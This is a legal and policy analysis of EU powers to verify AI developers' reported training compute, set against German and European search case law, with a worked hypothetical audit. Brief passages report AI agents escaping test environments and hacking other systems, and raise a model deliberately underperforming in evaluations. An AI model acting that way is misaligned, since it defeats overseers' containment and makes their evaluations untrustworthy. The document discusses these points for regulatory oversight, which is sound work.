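The BVerfG's decisions on Volkswagen and the US law firm Jones Day concern who can object to a search. Volkswagen had hired Jones Day to investigate its diesel emissions scandal internally. In March 2017, Munich prosecutors investigating Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi searched the law firm's Munich office under a judge's order. They seized files and electronic data from the internal investigation. Volkswagen, Jones Day and some of the firm's lawyers complained to the BVerfG, which refused on 27 June 2018 to admit any of the complaints for decision.

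Volkswagen could not rely on Article 13 because the premises were not its own. The BVerfG treated the seizure of Volkswagen's data as a separate interference, but considered it justified. German law mainly protects communications between a lawyer and a client who is accused in the case, and Volkswagen was not accused in the Munich investigation. The BVerfG feared that broader protection would let companies put incriminating documents beyond investigators' reach by giving them to their lawyers.

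Jones Day's complaint failed because the firm was based in the United States. Under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, fundamental rights apply to domestic legal persons, and the BVerfG has extended them to legal persons from other EU countries. The court did not consider the firm's Munich office independent enough to count as a domestic organisation. The individual lawyers could not rely on Article 13 either, because the offices were the firm's premises and not part of their private lives.

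A US company's German subsidiary can rely on Article 13 of the Basic Law for its own offices, but a branch without sufficient independence may be unable to bring a constitutional complaint about a search of its premises. This is a serious gap for US companies that operate in Germany through a branch. The branch still has the protections of ordinary German law, including the requirement for a judge's order and the right to appeal, and can rely on Article 8 of the Convention, which applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters.

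## Powers that EU law already gives over AI developers' compute records

The European Commission can order an AI developer to hand over records of its training compute and can fine the developer if they are false, but it cannot enter the developer's offices to look for them. In July 2026 the EU gave the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, detailed powers to inspect business premises. But those powers cover AI systems, meaning the products people use, whereas the compute rules apply to the models inside those products.

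### What developers must report

The compute rules concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act treats it as a model with systemic risk, and the developer has to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

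The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under recital 111 of the Act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run. A developer could therefore underreport its compute by leaving out a stage.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this duty applies during the model's development, so the Commission should hear about a large training run before the public does.

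The developer must also record its compute in the model's technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the training time and the computational resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations. The developer keeps this documentation and gives it to the AI Office on request. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write it unless the model has systemic risk, which can depend on how much compute was used to train it.

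The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change any of these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amendments, lists no change to the threshold, the duty to notify or Annex XI.

### Which records would expose a false figure

An outside authority can estimate training compute in two ways, according to *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. One starts from the hardware and the other from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

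Under the hardware method, the authority multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. For example, a developer that ran 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 30 days at 40% of their maximum speed would have used about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

For the parameter method, a common approximation for standard language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have needed about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

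These methods require different records. An official with access to a finished model can count its parameters but cannot tell from the model how many tokens the developer used. The best evidence for the hardware method is the cluster logs, which record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Logs may also be the only way to find a training run that the developer never declared, a problem the Joint Research Centre report discusses separately.

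### Asking for the logs

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer is complying. That wording is broad enough to cover cluster logs or cloud provider bills if the Commission needs them to check a compute figure. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

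The Commission does not need to suspect anything first, so it could use Article 91 for routine checks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) suggests sending requests to every company that has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules for complying with the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed can expect more requests.

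The developer finds and sends the records itself, so a dishonest one could edit a log or leave out a training run, and the Commission might have nothing to check the records against.

The main deterrent is the fine under Article 101, which the Commission can impose on a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request or supplies misleading information. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 has no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion, but a false compute figure would lead to a fine only if someone discovered that it was false.

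These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Evaluating the model

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts, and the Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which one program uses another.

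The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 2, the Commission adopts a decision specifying the technical means and conditions of access and setting a time limit. Access may extend to source code, model weights (the trained model's parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may include every level of access the developer's own employees have.

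This probably does not cover cluster logs. A developer may host a finished model on different machines from those it used for training, and a log of past jobs is not part of the model. On the other hand, employees can usually see such logs, and an evaluation may be used to check compliance with the Act, which includes the compute rules. But Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and an implementing regulation cannot extend a power set by the Act. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis if it requested the logs under Article 91 and used an evaluation to check the number of parameters.

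The regulation also gives officials no power to enter premises, seal rooms or call the police. Its technical conditions concern matters such as latency and throughput, which suit a remote connection. "Access to infrastructure" could in theory include entering a data centre. However, the EU explicitly set out a right of entry for AI systems in the same month, so it would be odd for it to leave the same right for models implicit in a phrase about hosting.

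An evaluation cannot be a surprise, because the developer learns about it from the Commission's decision, which must allow time to provide access. By then the developer has probably received a request for information, and perhaps an invitation to a "structured dialogue" about its internal procedures. It can also ask for more time, but the Commission may refuse if a delay would harm the investigation.

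The Commission also lacks a clear power to make a model developer preserve its logs in the meantime. It can order interim measures, but only in urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and only if there appears to be an infringement. A doubtful compute figure would rarely meet those conditions.

### Support and objections

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, supported the broad access powers. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) argued that evaluators who can use a model only through an API may miss systemic risks. For example, they could not tell if a model deliberately performed badly in a test.

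AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the phrase about employees' access. According to PPC Land, it called this "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and wanted the Commission to have only necessary and proportionate access. It also complained that a developer could not contest the terms before having to comply, and cited the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter.

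The final regulation keeps the reference to employees. It requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a looser standard than the association wanted.

The complaint about remedies is only partly convincing. The regulation provides no special procedure for contesting access, but a developer can ask the EU courts to annul a binding Commission decision and to suspend it in the meantime. Unlike Deutsche Bahn, the developer has at least some time to do so before officials gain access, though this advantage may be small if the deadline is very short.

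Article 2(3), under which the Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could record what evaluators do, deserves more criticism than it has received. Uuk welcomed the rule because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour. That is a good reason when evaluators are testing a model, but not when they are examining old training records, which stay the same whether or not anyone is watching. If officials examined cluster logs through this kind of access, a record of their searches would be the company's best evidence that they had gone too far. The rule allows logging to be switched off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, so a developer would have a good argument for keeping it on.

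Some comments seem to have changed the final text. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The final text gives them at least 21. Uuk had complained that experts did not have to declare their interests, and the final text now requires them to do so.

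### Officials who can enter premises

Product safety law goes further. Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, in which public authorities check that products on sale in the EU follow EU rules. Article 14(4) requires member states to give these authorities the power to make unannounced on-site inspections and to enter premises that a company uses for its business. The AI Act applies this regime to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises under Articles 88 to 94 of the Act.

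National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for two kinds. The first is systems that the developer of a general-purpose model, or another company in its corporate group, builds on that model, such as the developer's own chatbot. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and some systems used by law enforcement and financial institutions.

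The original AI Act had already given the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The July 2026 amendments spelled out how the Office may use those powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff, and seal rooms and records. They may also inspect remotely. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

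The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection, but it need not tell the company the subject and purpose until it conducts the inspection. It needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation and must notify the company of it, but it can use its powers before opening one. A surprise visit therefore seems possible, perhaps even without suspicion.

A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office can also order the company to retain data and documents, a power the Office lacks for models.

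### Could the AI Office use such a visit to check compute?

Article 75a probably doesn't allow an inspection if training compute is the reason for the visit. It allows inspections for tasks "under this Section", meaning the section of the AI Act on market surveillance. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are in another section, which provides for requests for information and evaluations but no inspections. The AI Office could argue that a chatbot depends on its model, so the model's training is relevant to supervising the chatbot. That may justify some questions about the model, but the developer's duty to report compute still concerns the model rather than the chatbot.

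Recital 33 of the amendments also supports a narrow reading. If the Act sets conditions for one of the AI Office's inspection powers, the office may not avoid them by relying on a more general power. The recital is about AI systems, but it would be strange if the office could more easily avoid the limits on its powers over models.

There is one narrow exception for high-risk AI systems, whose technical documentation, described in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, must include the computational resources used to develop and train them. If a developer built its own tool for screening job applicants, for example, the AI Office could have a legitimate reason to check that entry on site. This will not help the AI Office soon, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The exception also leaves out most chatbots, because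 they are not high-risk systems.

Officials might also come across compute records while inspecting a chatbot for another reason. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purpose of the AI Act. Because the compute rules are part of that Act, the office appears to be allowed to use the records against the model's developer. But if it had planned the visit with that use in mind, the developer could point to the *Deutsche Bahn* judgment, where officials had arrived knowing about a second suspicion that was not in their inspection decision.

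The power to enter premises also applies only in the EU, and many large developers train their models in the United States. A developer's office in Dublin or Munich may contain no training hardware, although its staff may be able to open the relevant logs on their computers. The text lets officials examine data in any medium, but does not say whether this includes data on a server in another country. It is also unclear whether a cloud company's data centre counts as the developer's premises when the developer only rents computing time there.

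### How French and German warrant rules come in

Under Article 75a, whether a judge must authorise an inspection of business premises depends on national law. Where authorisation is required, the AI Office must apply for it, and may do so in advance as a precaution. As with Commission competition inspections, the judge may check whether the planned coercion is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

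The answer may therefore differ between France and Germany, and will depend on what officials plan to do. German law and French competition law both require a judge's order for a search but not for every visit. If officials ran their own searches through a developer's servers, that would be hard to classify as just a visit in either country.

It is less clear whether the AI Office needs a judge's authorisation when the company cooperates. The rule refers to inspections that require authorisation, which could include a visit the company accepts. But the judge's task is to assess "coercive measures", and there are none if the company consents. Where national law leaves any doubt, the AI Office would do well to apply in advance to protect its evidence.

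National AI supervision laws matter more when a company builds a system on someone else's model, because a national authority then usually supervises the system. Article 14(3) of Regulation 2019/1020 lets each member state choose whether its authorities exercise their powers directly or must apply to a court. French and German AI supervision laws can therefore require a warrant for entry without contradicting EU law, or omit that requirement as far as the two countries' constitutions and Article 8 allow. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, and the authority's officials must then follow their national law.

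### The Digital Services Act

Some AI developers also fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 69 lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google and Meta both run such services and develop general-purpose models. A developer without such a service is largely outside these rules.

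Inspectors under the Digital Services Act look for breaches of that Act, such as a platform's failure to assess the risks of its recommendations. The number of operations a company used to train a model would seldom be relevant. If inspectors did find compute records, the Commission should use them to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, according to recital 32 of the AI Act amendments, and a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to agree.

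### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The reported concern is therefore how the companies contain their models, not whether their compute figures are false.

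Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission request information and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings. Formal proceedings are a step towards a possible fine, and give the two companies procedural rights such as access to the Commission's file once it has sent them its preliminary findings. Opening proceedings would not give the Commission a right to enter either company's offices to examine its models.

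The AI Office may also struggle to do the work. Christoph calls it "significantly underresourced" and notes that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A compute audit needs people who can read cluster logs and notice what is missing, and an office with few such people may be more likely to accept the figures it receives.

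## Testing a surprise compute audit against the case law

No EU law currently lets officials enter a developer's offices or data centres because they doubt its figure for training compute. Researchers have proposed such visits, mostly as part of future treaties between states. None of the proposals appears to apply Article 8 to the visits, and no court has ruled on one. Any assessment of whether a visit would be lawful therefore has to rely on judgments about bread cartels, tax returns and work emails.

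### What inspectors would look at

Several proposals borrow from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a surprise "challenge inspection" if it suspects another state of breaking the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar inspections for facilities that may have exceeded a compute threshold. It would combine them with routine audits of large data centres, data reported by the chips, and cloud companies' usage logs linked to verified customers.

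*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which countries keep a registry of their AI chips and inspectors check that a random sample of them is where the registry says. It describes this as technically feasible now, but politically difficult because of the access inspectors would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips. It cites US meat production as a precedent for having officials on private sites, because producers there cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

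A chip count shows how much a developer could have computed, but not how much it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore relies on compute accounting, in which the verifier tries to match all large-scale use of AI chips to activities that follow the rules.

Surprise helps most in finding uses of compute that the developer did not disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that auditors who want a high degree of confidence must know that nothing important is missing from what they receive, and that this is very difficult to establish. A company that knows the date of a visit has time to rename a job, delete a log or move work to other machines.

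Inspectors can already enter a data centre and count chips, but catching a company that has prepared to deceive them is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centres as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive. It also describes an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception. The framework's developers do not yet consider that level feasible.

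### A developer just below the threshold

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 80% of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. It used 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, and achieved 40% of that speed on average. The cluster's actual speed was therefore:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed, the reported figure corresponds to about 14.5 days of training. The cluster would reach the threshold after about 18 days and perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days.

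The number of chips and the speed at which they ran are worth checking, as well as the length of the run. If the chips had run at 50% of their peak speed, or if the developer had used 20,000 of them, 14.5 days would have been enough to reach the threshold.

Officials would want four kinds of record:

- Job scheduler logs, which would show when the run started and stopped.
- Power readings, which show how long the cluster was busy. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster would use about 7.8 gigawatt-hours in 14.5 days and 16 in 30 days.
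- The chip inventory, which shows how many chips the developer had and of what type.
- Billing records, if the developer rented the cluster. A 30-day run comes to about 11.5 million chip-hours, and a 14.5-day run to about 5.6 million.

Power and billing records could expose a discrepancy without explaining it. If the cluster was busy for 30 days, the developer might have spent the other 15.5 days fine-tuning the same model or generating training data for it, which counts towards the total, or training an unrelated model, which does not. The scheduler logs are the best evidence of how the developer used those days, but they are also the easiest records for it to edit. Bills are harder to falsify because the electricity supplier or cloud company keeps its own copy.

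This difference matters under Article 8 because an interference has to be necessary. An authority that can get the electricity bill from the supplier has little need to make a surprise visit for it, but has a much stronger case for one to see logs and equipment that only the developer controls.

### Is a machine hall a "home"?

The judgments on company offices apply only if Article 8 protects the place that officials enter. The closest precedent is *Leveau and Fillon v. France* (2005), a European Court of Human Rights case about an inspector who made unannounced visits to two pig farms in February 1997 to count the animals. French environmental law required farmers to notify the authorities of a medium-sized pig farm, and to obtain authorisation for more than 450 pigs.

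When Mr Leveau arrived late in the morning, the count was already under way. The inspector recorded about 210 pigs on his farm, for which Mr Leveau had not given notice. Mr Fillon was keeping around 600 meat pigs, 90 sows and a boar without authorisation. An appeal court fined each of them 3,000 francs.

The Strasbourg Court held unanimously that Article 8 did not apply. It said that calling a building for several hundred pigs a home would be "flying in the face of common sense". The inspector had entered only the pig buildings, which were separate from the farmers' houses, and had stayed out of the offices. The Court therefore never examined the law's provision letting inspectors visit "at any time", which looks like the kind of open-ended power it later criticised in Italy.

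A data hall also contains many machines and few people, and an official who counts chips against a compute threshold does much the same job as the inspector in 1997. If officials only counted chips and read the electricity meter, Article 8 might not apply to the visit.

Building an inspection regime on that possibility would be unwise. The two farmers had complained as individuals, and the Court suggested that the answer might be different if a company complained about entry to its head office or branches. An AI developer would complain as a company, and could cite *Colas Est*, which extended Article 8 to "other business premises". Officials who open messages or files on a server may also interfere with correspondence, which Article 8 protects whether or not the building is a "home". German constitutional law protects business premises regardless of how Article 8 applies.

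The decision suggests a sensible order for a visit. Officials could count the chips and read the meter first, and ask for the logs only if the numbers do not match the declaration. That order would make it easier for them to show that they had gone no further than necessary.

### Four ways to check the figure

Suppose an authority wants to know whether the invented developer trained its model for 14.5 days or 30. It could organise the visit in at least four ways. Whichever it chooses, the visit should cover only the four kinds of record, for one named model and the months in which the developer could have trained it.

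| | Commission inspection by decision | French search | German visit that becomes a search | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None for models at present | None; the existing power covers competition cases | Needs a specific right of entry | Needs a new statute |
| Grounds | Concrete signs of a false figure | Evidence from which a judge can presume an infringement | None for the visit, suspicion for the search | Binding selection criteria |
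| Who approves | The Commission, plus a national judge where national law requires one | Liberty and custody judge | The authority for the visit, a judge for the search | The authority, with written reasons |
| Later review | EU courts | Appeal court, on the order and on the conduct of the search | German courts | A court, plus a quick binding decision during the visit |
| Likely result, given a legal basis | Lawful | Lawful, and the safest of the four | Lawful until officials search without an order | Uncertain, but defensible |

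A Commission inspection of this kind would today fail the first of Article 8's three tests, and the matching condition in the Charter, because it has no legal basis. If the EU created one modelled on its competition rules, the result would depend mainly on the evidence. A former employee's statement that the run lasted a month would probably count as a concrete sign of an infringement, particularly if electricity data supported it. An inference from the model's performance would be weaker evidence, because better training methods can produce a better model with the same compute.

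EU judges would also look at the period the evidence covered, as they did in *Michelin*. Evidence about one run last spring would not justify an inspection of everything the developer had trained over five years. The Commission would also have to be careful what it told its inspectors. If it also suspected the developer of training on pirated books, *Deutsche Bahn* means it should either state that suspicion in the decision or leave it out of the briefing.

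In the French version, a judge would review the evidence before anyone entered the building. Article L450-4 of the Commercial Code would not cover the search, since a false compute figure is not a competition infringement. The Commission also supervises general-purpose models itself, so French officials would need a statute that let them act on its behalf. They could then show the judge the reported figure, the 14.5 days it implies, and their evidence for 30 days. The order could name the data hall, the model and the period.

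Such an order would answer the main objections in *Colas Est* and *Delta Pekárny*. The search could still breach Article 8 because of how officials carried it out. If they took engineers' entire mailboxes, and the appeal judge refused to look at particular messages the developer had identified as irrelevant, the Court would probably find a breach, as it did in *Vinci*.

The German version shows how a lawful visit can go wrong halfway through. In this hypothetical, a statute lets officials enter data centres during working hours to check compute declarations. Two officials arrive at ten in the morning, count the chips, read the meter and ask an engineer to display the scheduler logs. The logs show a run of 14.5 days, but the meter's history shows that the cluster was busy for 30 days. The engineer says there are no other logs.

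Up to this point, the visit is an inspection. If the officials now go through the storage system themselves for logs they think the engineer is hiding, they have begun a search and need a judge's order. They can phone a judge from the hall, and the mismatch gives them something specific to report. If they had come to look for hidden logs, they would probably have needed the order before they entered.

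A random audit starts without suspicion, so officials would have no evidence to show a French judge and no serious indicia for the EU courts. The best support for such an audit is the passage in *Italgomme* where the Strasbourg Court was prepared to accept binding selection criteria in place of suspicion. An AI statute could, for example, make every developer that reports between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP eligible for an audit and require officials to choose among them by lot. The hypothetical developer would be eligible, and officials could give it that reason in writing when they arrived.

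The lottery would also help to show that officials were not using the criteria to hide arbitrary choices, a concern the Court had in *Italgomme*. Outsiders could hardly find a pattern in visits to a dozen or so AI developers, but they could check a draw if the authority published how it worked. A lottery without criteria would be riskier, because the Court asked for reasons that justify the visit, and chance alone is a poor reason.

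Officials on a random audit should also have fewer powers than those on a search. In paragraph 139 of its judgment, the European Court of Human Rights considered the Italian audits a less serious interference because the officials had no coercive powers. Auditors who asked staff to produce the logs would be in a similar position. If they ran their own queries across the developer's storage, they could rely much less on the tax cases, and in Germany they would probably need a judge's order.

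### Would a judge's order spoil the surprise?

The company does not see the warrant application, and the judge in *Vinci* needed only two days to decide. These facts weaken the common argument that evidence may disappear while officials wait for a warrant.

Waiting a couple of days for judicial authorisation would rarely matter in a compute audit. If the training run ended months ago, a developer that wanted to falsify its logs has probably already done so. If the run is still going, the cluster will keep producing new evidence while the judge considers the application. A new power over models could also let the AI Office apply for authorisation in advance, as it already can for AI systems, avoiding the long delay in *Hoechst*.

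Random audits raise a more serious objection. A judge who requires suspicion would have to refuse every application for one, however fast the procedure was. Lawmakers who want random audits would therefore have to ask the judge to decide something else, such as whether the developer meets the selection criteria and whether the list of records is narrow enough. This review would take an hour rather than a week. Unlike the prosecutor's authorisation in *Edilsud*, it would be more than a formality, because the judge would have something definite to check.

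Permanent supervision would avoid the need for surprise audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions auditors who work inside a company with the same access as its employees, as US regulators do at major banks and nuclear power plants. But permanent supervision would be a far greater interference than one visit, and the state would need stronger reasons for it.

### Do the tax cases carry over to AI?

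The case for a random audit depends heavily on court judgments on tax. The comparison is good in some respects, because AI developers, like taxpayers, report figures about themselves that the authority cannot easily check from outside. The AI Act's duties to notify and document training compute could therefore play the same role in the reasoning as the duty to file a tax return.

The wider margin of appreciation for companies would also apply to AI developers, and a statute could deny auditors the use of force. The importance of checking tax also counted in Italy's favour. A developer that hides a training run above the threshold may escape its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a court could well consider that as serious as unpaid tax.

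However, the Court tied its conclusions to tax, and its efficiency argument for omitting prior scrutiny is much weaker for AI. A tax authority has too many companies to check to go to court about each one, whereas an AI regulator has far fewer developers to supervise and could apply to a court before every visit.

In *Leveau and Fillon*, the Court tolerated an unannounced count against a regulatory threshold outside tax law, but only because Article 8 did not apply. The case therefore gives no guidance on the safeguards a state needs when Article 8 applies. *Bernh Larsen* is also of limited help, because the company there had known about its audit for a year.

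The objection therefore should affect how a statute is drafted, but it doesn't rule out random audits. A short prior check by a judge or an independent body would take little work with so few developers, and the audit's legality would then depend much less on whether the Court extends its tax case law.

### When a cloud company owns the data centre

Many developers rent their chips, and a surprise visit to a rented cluster affects two companies. The cloud company can object to officials entering its building. The developer can object to officials reading its data there, but perhaps not to the entry itself, judging by the German case about Jones Day, in which Volkswagen had no rights over its law firm's office.

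A statute would have to give both companies access to a court and require officials to inform the developer. If officials explained the audit only to staff at another company's data centre, the developer might never learn about the visit, and the safeguards in *Italgomme* would be of little use to it.

Officials would also find it hard to justify taking other customers' data, because cloud companies normally keep each customer's data separate, unlike the companies that shared a server in *Bernh Larsen*.

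The cloud company's billing records may be a better target than the developer's files. In the invented case, an invoice for 11.5 million chip-hours would contradict the reported figure straight away, and it would contain no emails, source code or model weights. The cloud company also has less reason than the developer to falsify records, unless it owns part of the developer. But an invoice doesn't show which model the developer trained, and it leaves out any chips rented elsewhere.

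This check is harder than it should be because Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the bills from the developer but not from the cloud company. A right to request usage records from cloud companies would be less intrusive than a right to enter their buildings. If the EU introduced only the right of entry, developers could reasonably argue that it had skipped a less intrusive measure.

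### Engineers' laptops and model weights

The quickest way for officials to see scheduler logs will often be through an engineer's laptop. If the engineer also uses the laptop privately, officials may need prior approval to open it, under the Court of Justice's reservation in *Imagens Médicas Integradas*.

A compute audit can mostly avoid this problem, because the logs are on the cluster's servers and the laptop is only a way of reaching them. The developer could provide a clean computer, and an engineer could log in and display the records while officials watched. The officials would need approval to search the laptop only if they suspected that someone had saved a copy of the original logs on it, or had discussed in private messages how to change them. In that case, they could seal the laptop and apply for approval.

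Model weights and training code are among the most valuable things a developer owns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that leaks during verification could expose trade secrets and create serious security risks. Officials who took a copy of the weights to their own office would have to protect it from theft, possibly by foreign intelligence services.

Officials do not need a copy of a model's weights to check compute. They can count the model's parameters on the developer's own machines and leave with the number. If they copied the weights, the developer would have a good argument that the audit was disproportionate. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests further precautions, such as background checks on auditors and dividing the sensitive material among them.

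The European Commission's rules for evaluating models already contain some protection of this kind. Independent experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, and a developer can object to an expert who is not independent. A statute on compute audits could apply the same rules to inspectors.

In the longer term, hardware might make some visits unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices in data centres that could confirm how much compute and data a training run used, without revealing other details of the run. If the devices prove reliable, a developer that installs them could argue that a surprise visit no longer passes the necessity test. According to the paper, however, the devices reveal nothing about data centres that lack them, so an authority would still have reason to visit a developer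 it suspected of training a model in one.

### Training logs on servers abroad

If the invented cluster were in Texas, EU officials could not count the chips or read the meter. At most, they could visit the developer's office in Dublin and ask staff there to open the logs. The European Commission and Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer of security scanners, are disputing whether officials may insist on this.

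The Commission suspected that foreign subsidies to Nuctech were distorting competition in the EU. From 23 to 26 April 2024, its officials inspected the group's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries and asked for the mailboxes of several employees. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China. When the Commission told them to preserve and hand over the mailboxes, the subsidiaries went to court.

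In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the President of the General Court refused to suspend the inspection decision. The president reasoned that companies would have an incentive to store data outside the EU if the Commission could not request it from there. The subsidiaries had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes held on servers in China, for example from laptops connected to those servers. They also had not shown that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission, and in any case the validity of the decision depended on EU law.

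This was only an interim ruling, in which the president asked whether Nuctech had an arguable case and whether the matter was urgent. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains that the company lost its appeal in March 2025 mainly because it had not shown that complying would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026 and had not ruled by mid-June. According to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note by the law firm that represents Nuctech, a central question is whether 21 mailboxes archived in China are "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection".

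For a compute audit, the interim reasoning would help the authority if an engineer in Dublin could open the Texas logs. But if the General Court makes the authority's right to the logs depend solely on whether the EU office can open them in practice, a developer could defeat an audit by changing a few account permissions so that only its US staff have access. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to keep a copy of their scheduler logs available in the EU.

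Foreign governments may also forbid companies to cooperate. In May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border measures against Nuctech unlawful and prohibited anyone from helping to carry them out. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports a second order in August, after the Commission requested information from Chinese banks while investigating the e-commerce company JD.com. A Chinese AI developer could likewise be fined in the EU for withholding its training logs and penalised in China for handing them over. Simmons & Simmons expects the EU courts' final ruling on Nuctech to affect investigations in other fields, possibly including AI.
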